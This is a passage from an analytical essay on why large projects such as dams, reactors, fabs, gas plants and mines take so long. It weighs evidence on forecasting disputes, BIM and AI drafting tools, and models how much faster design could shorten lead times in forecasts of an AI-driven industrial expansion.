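This argument rules out only errors that are equally likely in both directions. A task that must wait for several deliveries will often start late even if the estimate for each delivery was honest. Flyvbjerg and Budzier would probably reply that an experienced planner should know this and allow more time. But a project's lateness alone isn't enough to tell whether its planner was optimistic, dishonest or using a poor method. Ansar and colleagues say that delusion and deception are hard to separate in practice.

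Others consider incomplete project definition more important. According to Budzier, most projects spend 3 to 5 percent of their cost on planning, while those that meet all their targets spend 20 to 30 percent. Only about 110 projects of many kinds, or 0.5 percent of the database, met all their targets. The 20 to 30 percent range also exceeds the rough estimate given earlier for all the engineering of a process plant, so it is a poor guide to what a refinery owner should spend.

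Size and complexity also matter. Ansar and colleagues found that each extra year of planned dam construction was associated with a cost overrun about 5 to 6 percent higher. They concluded that planners forecast the distant future badly, but bigger dams also have longer schedules, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and size. Sovacool and Ryu found that costs escalated more on energy projects larger than 1,561 megawatts.

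Faster design could prevent some delays if engineers miss part of the scope because they run out of time. It would help less if a minister insists on an opening date before the next election, though a finished design would make an impossible date harder to defend.

### The dispute over Flyvbjerg's figures

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 study of transport costs on which much of Flyvbjerg's later work builds. They argued that its method was flawed and that its evidence did not justify blaming overruns on delusion and deception. Flyvbjerg measures overruns against the estimate at the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected to this baseline and preferred the estimate at the signing of the contract, which usually gives a smaller overrun.

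The choice of baseline also affects measured schedule overruns. Suppose an owner approves a plant that is due to open 48 months later. A contract signed in month 12 moves the opening to month 66, and the plant opens in month 72. The overrun is 50 percent when measured from the approval (72 months instead of 48), but 11 percent when measured from the contract (60 months instead of 54).

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract is right for judging contractors, but they wanted to know whether decision makers had accurate information when they approved a project. They agreed that their sample was not representative, because it included only projects with reliable data, but argued that true overruns are worse than the reported ones, since well-run projects keep better records.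 They also cited earlier work by Love in which 55 of 58 Australian transport projects exceeded their budgets even when measured from the contract.

Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) replied in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency to plan too optimistically, is an artefact of the research methods used.

Flyvbjerg's baseline is better for forecasting when a newly approved plant will open, because a contract signed a year later can't inform a forecast made at approval. His critics have the better argument about causes, because comparing estimates with results shows that planners underestimated, but not what they believed or wanted at the time.

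### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, an idea that *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster collects comparable finished projects, works out how their overruns were distributed, and adjusts the new plan according to how much certainty the owner wants. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend using at least 20 to 30 projects.

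In their example for dams, an owner who wants an even chance of keeping to budget should add 34 percent to the cost estimate, and one who wants an 80 percent chance should add 104 percent. Their schedule data can be used in a similar way for a dam planned to take 60 months. Half of past dams overran by more than 27 percent, so the owner has about an even chance of finishing within 76 months. Six percent overran by 127 percent or more, so the owner has about a 94 percent chance of finishing within 136 months.

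Canadian dams overran their schedules by 13 percent on average and dams elsewhere by 43 percent. A 60-month plan for a Canadian dam therefore becomes 68 months using the Canadian average, or 86 using the average for dams elsewhere. The difference was statistically significant, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier had only 19 Canadian dams. For costs, they used dams from every country because the difference between Canada and the rest was not significant.

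Another problem, as *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) points out, is that forecasters divide delay by planned duration without a clear reason to think that delay grows in proportion to duration. A six-month strike adds 25 percent to a two-year project but only 6 percent to an eight-year one. If the length of many delays doesn't depend on the length of the project, percentages from short projects will exaggerate the risk to long ones.

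New designs are even harder to forecast. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says the method does not apply to radically different nuclear plants. But Budzier says the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is a team that calls its project unique. Adding the average nuclear overrun to Vogtle 3's 56-month plan would have given about 92 months, much closer to the 124 the reactor took. This check is rough because the plan started at first concrete, while the average starts at the decision to build.

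There is little evidence that the method has improved schedule forecasts in practice. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), by developers of the method, claims the method has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting. But it describes their first practical use of the method in planning as still under development, so the claim can't have rested on results from that use. In 2003, the British government introduced the method for approving projects. Its guidance also recommends adjusting schedules, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that this rarely happens.

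Oxford listed Britain's High Speed 2 railway among projects that had benefited from Flyvbjerg and Budzier's work, in a case study for the REF, the national assessment of university research. But The Economist, which notes that Flyvbjerg's team helped assess the railway's risks, reports that costs have doubled and that the first passengers may not travel until the 2030s. Better forecasts don't speed up construction, so the fair test is whether projects meet their adjusted dates more often. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of this for schedules.

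### The time left when nothing runs late

Eliminating every overrun would still leave the planned duration. The share of the actual time that it would save is:

saving = overrun ÷ (1 + overrun)

A dam with the median overrun of 27 percent would have taken 21 percent less time if it had finished on schedule, and a nuclear plant with the average overrun of 65 percent would have taken 39 percent less. The average dam would have taken 73 months instead of 103, not counting the years its owner spent preparing it for approval.

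Faster design can shorten the planned schedule if the design work is on the critical path, even on a project that would have finished on time. More honest forecasting reduces the overrun without making the project finish sooner. If the owner of an average dam had announced a schedule of 103 months at the start, the dam would have opened on the same day with no overrun.

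## What building models, digital twins and AI tools have done to schedules

Better design and planning software might help plants open sooner. Builders have used such software for more than two decades, while AI tools for permit documents are newer.

| Tool | What it does | How it could save time |
|---|---|---|
| Building information modelling (BIM) | Stores the plant as 3D objects with data such as size and material | Changing an object once updates every drawing that shows it |
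| Clash detection | Finds places where objects from different designers' models overlap | Engineers move a pipe on screen before a crew finds a beam in its way |
| Construction simulation, or 4D modelling | Links each object to its task in the schedule | Planners notice that two crews need the same room in the same week |
| Digital twin | Updates a model with scans and sensor readings from the real site or plant | Managers notice late or misplaced work sooner |
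| Generative design | Produces many layouts that satisfy stated limits | Engineers compare more options in less time |
| Schedule optimiser | Tries many task orders and crew assignments | Planners find a shorter sequence |
| Language model | Searches, drafts and checks text | Applicants and agencies spend less time on documents |

The number of clashes found is a poor measure of time saved. Suppose a crew would have lost a week on site waiting for a misplaced duct to be redrawn. If the duct work has two weeks of float, finding the clash early saves that week's wages but does not bring the opening forward.

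### Early results from Stanford

Much of the early evidence comes from Stanford University's Center for Integrated Facility Engineering (CIFE), which works with companies in the industry. *Framework & Case Studies Comparing Implementations & Impacts of 3D/4D Modeling* (Gao and Fischer, 2008) describes 32 projects from 1997 to 2008, ranging from Finnish apartment buildings to a Samsung chip fab. At an office project in Oulu, Finland, 3D modelling and joint work on the details cut each design review from five or six weeks to two or three. Architects on a housing project said they spent half as much time on design documents.

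Gao and Fischer had no comparison group of projects built without models. They relied mainly on interviews with people they met through CIFE and its member companies, and for 17 projects they interviewed only one person. CIFE researchers, students or visitors had taken part in the modelling on 16 projects. Gao and Fischer classed the time savings as "perceived" effects.

A widely quoted list of benefits, credited to CIFE's data on 32 projects, includes up to 80 percent less time to prepare a cost estimate but only up to 7 percent less project time, or about two and a half months on a 36-month project. These are best cases, so the typical project presumably saved less.

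Companies that worked with CIFE have reported much larger savings. According to the construction trade magazine ENR, one called Sera cut construction time by 67 percent. Another, GPLA, made each phase of its work about 30 percent shorter than the last, so the third took about half as long as the first. The contractor DPR reported 30 percent faster delivery, according to ENR's summary of a CIFE programme. These companies chose which results to announce, and other changes could explain part of the savings. GPLA's crews, for example, would probably have become faster with practice anyway.

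Some of the most striking figures are for single tasks. The engineering firm Arup and CIFE cut one structural design cycle from four hours to three seconds. Running that cycle 50 times during a project would save 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work, so a building that took three years would open at most five weeks sooner. The Beck Group, a design-build firm, reported 48 percent fewer working hours, according to ENR, but reducing working hours doesn't necessarily bring the completion date forward.

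Surveys of users give more modest figures. BuiltWorlds' *Cascading & cumulative, BIM benefits multiply on complex projects* reports that 40 percent of owners thought BIM sped up complex projects by 5 percent or more. These figures are opinions, and an owner who has paid for BIM cannot know how long the same project would have taken without it.

### Similar projects with and without BIM

Barlish (2011), in *How To Measure the Benefits of BIM*, made a better comparison, using four projects to install tools in an unnamed chip maker's existing fabs. Two earlier projects used 2D drawings, and two pilot projects used 3D models in similar parts of the fab. Barlish divided each project's actual duration by the company's standard duration for the work, so that large jobs would not look slow because of their size. The figures came from the company's records, which its project managers helped to check.

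Barlish concluded that BIM had high potential to benefit tool installation but that the returns would vary by project. Four projects are too few to separate the effect of the models from that of the crews. The pilots also came later, when the company had more experience, and managers may have given them extra attention. The company had chosen the areas with the most complex installations, where models probably help most.

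Even a large saving on this work would shorten a new fab's total lead time only slightly. At the hypothetical fab described earlier, crews install the first set of tools in eight months. If BIM cut that by a quarter, it would save two months out of 62, provided the tools arrived in time.

The National Academies' *Lifecycle BIM for Infrastructure* (2023) describes another possible comparison, the four-phase rebuilding of the Kew Gardens road interchange in New York. The first contract, worth $152 million, had no BIM requirements. The second, worth $106 million, required BIM for similar work under the same type of contract. Comparing their delays would avoid some of the usual differences between projects, but with only one contract of each kind, a single buried pipe or strike could account for the result.

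There is even less public evidence on how digital twins, generative design and schedule optimisers affect completion dates. An optimiser's saving is usually the difference between two computed schedules, as in DuPont's critical path trial, and the work on site may not follow either one.

Tests of AI on engineering drawings mostly measure accuracy. *DrafterBench* (2025) gives AI agents 1,920 tasks based on real revisions of civil engineering drawings, such as adding text or changing a table. It scores agents on whether they follow the instructions and call the right software functions. To learn how much sooner a drawing reaches the site, researchers would also have to time the checking and approval that follow.

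### Two decades of slow productivity growth

Construction productivity has probably been flat or grown only slowly since builders adopted these tools. If most projects had achieved the largest gains claimed for the tools, those gains should be visible in industry statistics.

DPR also reported 20 percent higher productivity. If the whole industry had gained that much over 20 years, it would have added about 0.9 percent a year to productivity growth. If only a quarter of the industry had, it would have added about 0.24 percent a year. The disputed corrections for building quality are larger than 0.24 percent a year, so a moderate gain among a minority of firms could have occurred without showing up in the statistics. Given the same statistics, it is unlikely that most firms gained 20 percent, unless something else was slowing crews down.

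Productivity is also an imperfect measure of duration, since a project can use fewer hours of labour and still wait for a turbine. The statistics include many small housebuilders, and a large plant is more likely than a house to have a detailed model.

### Why faster tasks may not shorten projects

Float explains part of the gap, as it did at the plant with the slow machine. The figures credited to CIFE fit this pattern, because preparing a cost estimate 80 percent faster brings the opening date forward only if the project is waiting for the estimate.

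Designers may also spend the time they save on better or more complicated designs. ENR's list of results includes a 328-fold increase in the number of design versions. Gao and Fischer's cases include the Walt Disney Concert Hall in Los Angeles and the Stata Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose irregular shapes would be hard to build from flat drawings. An owner who uses a model to build something more ambitious benefits even if construction takes as long as before.

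Contracts can discourage designers from doing work that would help the builder. An architect who spends an extra month adding detail to a model bears the cost, while the builder saves time on site. A builder hired after the design is finished also has no chance to point out beforehand what would be hard to build. Gao and Fischer found the benefits greatest when all the main parties helped create and use the models. In the survey that BuiltWorlds describes, 63 percent of owners and 72 percent of contractors considered it important to involve specialist contractors early.

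Some companies have also adopted the tools only in part. The chip maker Barlish studied produced 3D models alongside its 2D drawings, which gave its designers more work. Gao and Fischer wrote in 2008 that few teams used the models widely and continuously. Partial adoption may explain the weak early results and should matter less as the tools spread, but float would remain even if every company used them fully.

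### AI and environmental reviews

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed PermitAI, a set of AI tools for environmental reviews, with money from the Department of Energy. Staff can use the tools to search old reviews, sort public comments and draft sections of new documents.

*PermitAI*, a presentation by the tools' developers at PNNL, reports that beta testers did their research about 50 percent more efficiently. It also reports that processing comments took 94 percent less time on average, across more than ten uses at four agencies. PNNL is seeking commercial partners and funding for the tools, so it has an interest in good results. The presentation does not report that any approval came earlier because of the tools.

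Researchers have also tested language models on environmental impact statements. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) tested whether models could answer questions about the statements that experts had prepared with the help of GPT-4. In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues had AI agents write sections of the statements. Nineteen experts prepared 102 tasks from published statements, and each task listed the references to use and described what the section should contain.

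The agents averaged about 8 to 14 minutes per draft. AI judges scored the drafts from 1 (seriously flawed) to 5 (fully correct and complete). The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 3.75 overall, with 4.54 for clarity but only 3.47 for accuracy. Experts scored drafts for 25 of the tasks and gave Claude Code an average of 4.10. They saw only the draft that the AI judges had rated best of five, which probably raised the scores.

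Some of the quick drafts from OpenAI's Codex took more work to correct than an expert would have needed to write the section without AI. Agents scored no lower on the sections that experts expected to take people the most effort, so they might save more time there. The study used 2025 models, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

OpenAI (2026), which employs one of the paper's co-authors, says the experts estimated that agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15 percent of drafting time. Acharya and colleagues measured the quality of the drafts and the agents' running time, but did not report a timed comparison of people working with and without AI.

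In the earlier example of a 26-month review, drafting took four months, so cutting that time by 15 percent would bring the decision forward by about 18 days. If sorting the public comments took two weeks, cutting that time by 94 percent would save another 13 days. Even with both savings, the review would take about 25 months, because the field surveys would still take twelve.

The saving could be larger where reviews are waiting for the same staff. Suppose one team drafts four statements in a row, at four months each. If it saves 15 percent of the time on each, it finishes the fourth 2.4 months earlier. But opponents of a project can also use AI to write more and longer comments, which would take up some of the time saved.

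OpenAI expects the average time to approval for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks". Most federal reviews of energy projects already take days or weeks. To approve a large mine or transmission line in weeks, the agency would have to do much more than write faster. Zapatka and Landau note that researchers have lacked the accessible data they need to work out which parts of a review cause the delays. PNNL's collection of past reviews may help them do that, which could be more useful than faster drafting.

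In PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026), Acharya says the systems still need human oversight. An agency that relied on a wrong fact might have to correct the statement later or defend it in court, which could take far more than 18 days.

### AI and reactor licences

Reactor developers have to prepare similar paperwork. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's AI tools to put together the engineering and safety reports that applicants need for construction permits and operating licences.

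Such tools could save more time for a reactor than for a mine waiting for field surveys, because much of a licence review consists of written questions and answers. In the earlier example, answering each question in 30 days instead of 60 saved four months over four rounds. AI could also find inconsistencies before the developer applies, so that the regulator has fewer questions. It would help less with questions whose answers depend on a valve test or a new fuel.

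No published comparison appears to show that AI has changed a reactor's approval date. The construction permits of 2026 came faster than earlier ones, but experience and political pressure probably explain much of the difference. Researchers would need similar applications prepared without AI to isolate its effect, but few developers apply in any one year.

### What a convincing test would look like

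An agency could choose at random which new environmental reviews get AI tools. It would compare how long reviews with and without the tools take from the developer's application to the final decision, including reviews still unfinished when the study ended. Measuring from the notice of intent would miss any work that had moved to before the notice. Independent experts would also have to check the documents for errors without knowing which ones were written with AI tools.

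Such a test would need many reviews, because their durations vary so much. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real saving at the usual level of statistical significance, a rough rule is:

reviews in each group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ saving)²

If review durations have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 20 months and AI saves three months, the agency needs about 710 reviews in each group. Federal agencies finished 1,903 impact statements in the 15 years to 2024, or about 127 a year, so finishing enough for both groups would take around 11 years. A test on more uniform reviews, such as those of solar farms, would need fewer, but its results might not apply to mines.

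Chip makers could test BIM much sooner, since a large fab can hold 2,000 tools. A company could choose at random which tools get a full 3D design and measure the days from the start of design until each tool is ready for use. It would also have to record when the next crew was ready to start, because finishing a tool ten days early does not open the fab any sooner if the engineers who qualify it still arrive on the original date.

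## How much lead time faster design and planning could remove

Faster design brings a plant's opening forward only if it shortens the critical path. Let c be the share of critical-path time spent on design, planning and other thinking, and s the factor by which software speeds up that work. Then:

new time = old time × (1 − c + c ÷ s)

If design and planning take up a share c of a project's lead time and become s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ s). This factor can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − c), even if design and planning take no time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

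| c | Time saved if thinking is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 10% | 1.11 times |
| 0.3 | 15% | 27% | 30% | 1.43 times |
| 0.6 | 30% | 54% | 60% | 2.5 times |

Most of the gain comes from the first improvements. If thinking takes 30 percent of a project's time (c = 0.3), making it ten times faster removes 27 percent of the total. Thinking then makes up only 4 percent of the remaining time, so another tenfold speedup would save less than 4 percent more.

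The formula holds only while the critical path stays the same. At the invented plant whose machine took 36 months to deliver, only 12 of the 24 months of design were critical, so c was 12 ÷ 78, or 0.15. If the machine took 24 months instead, the plant would open in month 72, both design tasks would be critical, and c would rise to 0.33. Instant design would then open the plant in month 54, not month 48 as the formula predicts, because the building would be ready six months before the machine. Planners have to recalculate c once the machine becomes the bottleneck, because c is then zero for any detailed engineering that remains.

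### How long a gas plant takes to build

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the exhaust heat to make steam that drives a second turbine. The owners of several large American plants have published their construction plans.

| Plant | Megawatts | Site work begins | Planned operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandow Lakes, Texas | 1,200 | Summer 2025 | 2028 |
| Basin Ranch, Texas | 1,350 | November 2025 | 2029 |
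| Monroe County, Georgia | 1,425 | Second quarter of 2026 | 2029 |

The dates come from the American Public Power Association, Maddela (2025) and Cook (2026) respectively. They imply two and a half to four years on site, depending on the month each plant opens. These are planned times, and fossil-fuel plants have overrun their schedules by about a third on average.

Figures for the time before construction are harder to find. S&P Global (2024) reported in August 2024 that an electric cooperative planned to start building a 900-megawatt gas plant in summer 2026 and open it in 2029, so at least two of the five years until opening would pass before construction. None of these sources gives the time spent on engineering. Gas Processing News' *Argan Inc.’s Gemma Power Systems to proceed on EPC contract* (2025) reports that the contractor at Sandow Lakes received its notice to proceed only a few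 months before construction was due to start. Its engineers must therefore have done much of the detailed design either before the notice or during construction.

### Four schedules compared

The calculation below covers a gas plant, a first-of-a-kind reactor, a US fab and a copper mine. Many of the durations are assumptions, and the rest are rounded from real projects and published averages.

The owner of a gas plant reserves a turbine after three months of design and receives it 60 months later. In July 2026, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Installation and start-up take another 18 months. While waiting for the turbine, the owner finishes the front-end design (nine months), obtains approvals (18 months), does enough detailed engineering to start work (six months) and prepares the site (18 months).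 That work ends in month 54, nine months before the turbine arrives, so doing it faster would not shorten the lead time.

Preparing the reactor's application takes 36 months, close to the 38 at Clinch River. Design is the limiting step for 24 of those months and testing for the other 12. The review takes 24 months, as at Kemmerer. Another 12 months pass before first concrete, and construction and start-up take 120 months. Both periods are slightly shorter than at Vogtle 3.

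**Fab.** Design takes four months and permits take ten before construction starts. The first wafers come 24 months later, and ramp-up takes another 24. Learning cycles determine the length of half the ramp-up, and engineers' analysis takes up a quarter of each cycle, which adds three months of thinking to the critical path.

For the mine, drilling and tests take 48 months, studies 18, permits 48, financing 18, construction 28 and ramp-up 30. The total is about two years shorter than the published averages imply because the owner never leaves the deposit idle to wait for a better price.

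We assume that avoidable rework and waiting take up 15 percent of the time spent on site works and start-up at the gas plant, construction at the fab, and construction and ramp-up at the mine. For the reactor we assume 30 percent, because Vogtle 3 took more than twice as long as planned. We also assume that fast approvals take a third of the present time.

| Months on the critical path | Gas plant | Reactor | Fab | Copper mine |
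|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | First design work | First design work | First design work | Discovery |
| Clock stops | Commercial operation | Commercial operation | Full output | Full output |
| Design and analysis | 3 (assumed) | 24 (assumed) | 7 (assumed) | 18 (assumed) |
| Approvals | 0 (assumed) | 24 | 10 (assumed) | 48 (assumed) |
| Work exposed to rework and waiting | 18 | 120 | 24 | 58 |
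| Everything else | 60 | 24 (partly assumed) | 21 (partly assumed) | 66 (partly assumed) |
| **Total now** | **81** | **192** | **62** | **190** |
| Design is instant | 78 | 168 | 55 | 172 |
| Saving (range) | 4% (0–11%) | 13% (6–19%) | 11% (3–19%) | 9% (3–16%) |
| Rework and waiting also go | 75 | 132 | 51 | 163 |
| Saving (range) | 7% (1–16%) | 31% (13–50%) | 17% (5–31%) | 14% (5–25%) |
| Approvals are also fast | 75 | 116 | 45 | 131 |
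| Saving (range) | 7% (1–29%) | 40% (19–59%) | 28% (13–43%) | 31% (17–44%) |

The ranges combine the least and most favourable assumptions. Critical design and analysis lasts 12 to 36 months for the reactor, 2 to 12 for the fab and 6 to 30 for the mine. Rework and waiting take 5 to 30 percent of the exposed time, except for the reactor, where they take 10 to 50 percent. Fast approvals take a quarter to half of the present time. For the gas plant, the range also depends on when the owner orders the turbine.

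Making design instant would by itself save about a tenth of the lead time at the reactor, fab and mine, and less at the gas plant. The other savings depend less directly on faster thinking. Software could prevent some rework by finding design errors before crews build them, but not the rework needed when an inexperienced welder's joints fail inspection. Approvals would speed up only if authorities chose to use the software and trusted its results.

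If engineers finished every drawing for the reactor before first concrete, crews would also redo less work, so the first step would already save some of the 36 months counted in the second. Faster design alone could then save well over 13 percent.

At the fab, equipment delivery could start to limit the schedule. With all three improvements, crews would be ready for the first tools in month 15. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, puts the delivery time for chip-making equipment at about 12 to 18 months. If the lithography machines took 18 months, an owner that ordered them on the first day would still wait three months for them.

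Completing the mine's studies instantly would save 18 months. Better analysis of the rock could save another 24 months if it let geologists finish drilling and testing in half the time. Nobody knows whether such a large reduction is possible, because the information geologists still need is underground.

In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a chip engineer at Samsung guesses that if AI did all office work at ten times human speed, chip output would grow only 20 to 30 percent faster. If growth were proportional to the speed of the work, c would be about 0.19 to 0.26, roughly twice the fab's 0.11 in the table, but his estimate covers production as well as construction. He says he would change his mind if, for example, ASML scaled up to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years.

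### When the turbine takes five years

Instant design would cut the gas plant's lead time by only three months, from 81 to 78. It would save no time if the owner had reserved a turbine before starting the design.

Faster design would save more time for an owner that waited for its permits before ordering the turbine. That owner would order in month 30 and open the plant in month 108, and instant design would let it open 12 months earlier. But it could save 27 months without new software by reserving the turbine in month 3, though it might lose the down payment if the permits never came.

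The time saved depends on the length of the turbine queue. If turbines took 24 months to arrive, the plant would open in month 72, limited by design, approvals and site works. Instant design would then save 18 months, or 25 percent, which is six times as many months as it saves with the longer queue.

GE Vernova expects its queue of turbines under contract to grow from 122 gigawatts in September to at least 130 by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026).

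### Designing around the bottleneck

The table's main weakness is that it assumes owners will keep building the same kinds of plant from the same parts. Much faster and less expensive design could change what they build. Engineers rarely redesign a whole power plant to avoid one late component, because the redesign would cost too much and take too long. If design took almost no time or money, they could do this for every shortage.

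The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* takes this idea much further, describing a solar power system designed to reproduce quickly. Its panels last one year instead of the usual 25, so they need much less material. Even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the system could generate enough energy in about ten days to build a copy of itself. Its capacity could double in about 16 days, including the factories and the time to build them. The design needs no large turbines or forgings. The post rejects large nuclear plants for this purpose partly because they take so long to build.

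That result assumes abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell, the perovskite tandem, that manufacturers do not yet make at scale. It is also a limit on how fast energy production could grow once the right factories exist. According to the post, robots and chips have longer supply chains and could hold back the rest of the economy. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, say they know of no other public estimate of how quickly AI could build a specific technology. They want many more, with different assumptions about the AI.

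With today's technology, avoiding a scarce part such as a turbine can slow growth in other ways. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a fully automated economy that runs largely on fossil fuels can grow at a rate of 0.79 a year, doubling in about ten and a half months. The same economy powered by solar panels and batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, grows at only 0.45 a year and doubles in about 18 months. A single owner who faces a five-year queue for turbines could still build faster by avoiding them.

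Better coordination could also save time. Suppose a plant needs 1,000 critical deliveries, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of arriving on time. The chance that all of them do is 37 percent. If software monitored every supplier and fixed problems early enough to raise each delivery's chance to 99.99 percent, the chance that all arrive on time would rise to 90 percent. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that AI could track every worker on a complicated project and adjust the plan in real time. It estimates that better-run organisations could produce about three times as much, based on the gap between top firms and average ones. Part of that gap may come from better equipment or locations, which better coordination would not provide.

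The third possibility is to expand the factories that make the scarce parts. Suppose a turbine maker ships 20 turbines a year and has 120 on order, so a new customer waits six years. If AI helped the maker double its output after one year, that customer would wait three and a half years. If the expansion took three years, the customer would wait four and a half, and if it took six, the customer would still wait six.

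How much this helps therefore depends on how long the expansion takes. Forethought estimates that a new factory takes one to two years to build, although very ambitious projects have taken less than one. A foundry for turbine blades might then need three years to qualify, and a forge could take seven years in all. A new fab takes about five years to reach full output. These factories have their own permits, site works, queues and construction, so faster design would shorten their lead times only modestly, as it does in the table.

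This reply is strongest for the first few years after AI becomes much more capable. It is weaker where expansion needs no new building. GE Vernova, for example, raised its output by about two thirds mainly by adding machines inside its existing factories. It is also weaker where software could replace a forged part with one that ordinary workshops can already make.

The delay also matters less for projects that start later or take longer. If customers keep ordering 20 turbines a year and the maker doubles its output after three years, a customer who orders then will wait three years instead of six. Even with instant design and fast approvals, the mine in the table would not begin construction until almost seven years after discovery. By then, companies could have built and qualified many of the factories the mine depends on.

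Even without advanced AI, output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years, according to Forethought. These goods are mass-produced, and makers can add many similar production lines at once. Large forgings and EUV mirrors come from a few specialised suppliers, so their output would probably grow more slowly at first. An AI that could choose between technologies would have good reason to prefer mass-produced ones.

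### What the AI forecasts count as lead time

Forecasts of an automated economy usually include construction but leave out much of what comes before it. The table compares the phases they include, using the case with advanced AI for the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Forecast | Design | Approvals | Order queues | Construction | Start-up and ramp-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 1 | No | No | No | Yes | Equipment start-up only |
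| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 3 | No | Removed | No | Yes, at the fastest known pace | Yes |
| Forethought | No | No | No | Yes, 1–2 years | No |
| Epoch AI, new fab | Not separately | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Partly |
| Epoch AI, large power plant | No | No | No | Yes | No |

In part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a one-year delay before new structures become useful lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.60 a year, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.49. None of these figures includes a delay for equipment.

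These delays are shorter than the construction times they represent. An owner spends money gradually, so if a plant takes four years to build, the average dollar sits idle for about two. The growth rate of 0.49 therefore applies to an economy whose structures take about four years to build. Construction of the gas plant takes about three years, which corresponds to an 18-month delay and a growth rate between 0.49 and 0.60. The reactor's ten years correspond to a five-year delay, longer than any in the calculation. The post's central case uses a six-month delay, or about a year of construction. According to the post, robot crews working around the clock could build in three to six months.

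Part 3 explains why delays matter more as growth speeds up. In a simple economy where all new capital arrives after the same delay:

growth = growth without delay × e^(−growth × delay)

If the economy would grow at 0.79 per year without delay, a one-year delay cuts growth to about 0.49. Making factories twice as productive doubles growth without delay to 1.58 but raises actual growth only to about 0.75, because an economy that could grow faster loses more by waiting for unfinished plants.

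Part 3 also deliberately leaves out order queues. It counts three months to make a power transformer, although the average buyer recently waited more than two years. Leaving out queues makes sense for an economy that has been growing steadily for years, because its factories would have expanded along with their orders, but less so for the first years after a breakthrough, when new projects would join existing queues.

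If design costs almost nothing, a project waiting for a permit ties up little capital. In a steadily growing economy, owners could therefore apply years ahead at little loss. But they could not apply early for a boom they did not foresee, so the first wave of plants would face the full approval delay.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a fully automated economy to double in well under two years even with construction delays. He accepts that regulation would slow this growth but argues that construction would move to places with looser rules. Moving could avoid slow permits, but building in a new place can also add delays, as it did for TSMC's first fab in Arizona.

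A Forethought note gives a similar doubling time for the number of robots, about a year. Forethought calculates that a robot could earn back its cost in five months. Doubling the number of robots that quickly would require new factories within weeks, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then settles on about one year after allowing for cheaper labour. It expects companies to convert existing factories first, which would delay the need for new ones. The note leaves out permits, grid connections and supplier queues, so its estimate is more plausible for converted factories than for new industrial sites with their own power plants. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, chip production probably has the longest delay of the steps by which AI could improve AI.

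Epoch AI's estimates are the closest to the lead times in the worked schedules. It estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits, compared with just over five for the fab in the table. The difference is small because Epoch's estimate ends somewhere between the first chips and full output. Epoch expects lead times to grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in an AI company's computing power, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

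Epoch's estimate of two to three years for a very large power plant is harder to reconcile with the gas plant's 81 months. Epoch chose the low end of a historical range of two to six years for construction because it expected strong demand from AI companies to overcome some of the usual obstacles. Three years is realistic for a developer that already has its permits and a turbine on the way, but one that joins the queue for a large turbine in late 2026 would still be waiting for it three years later.
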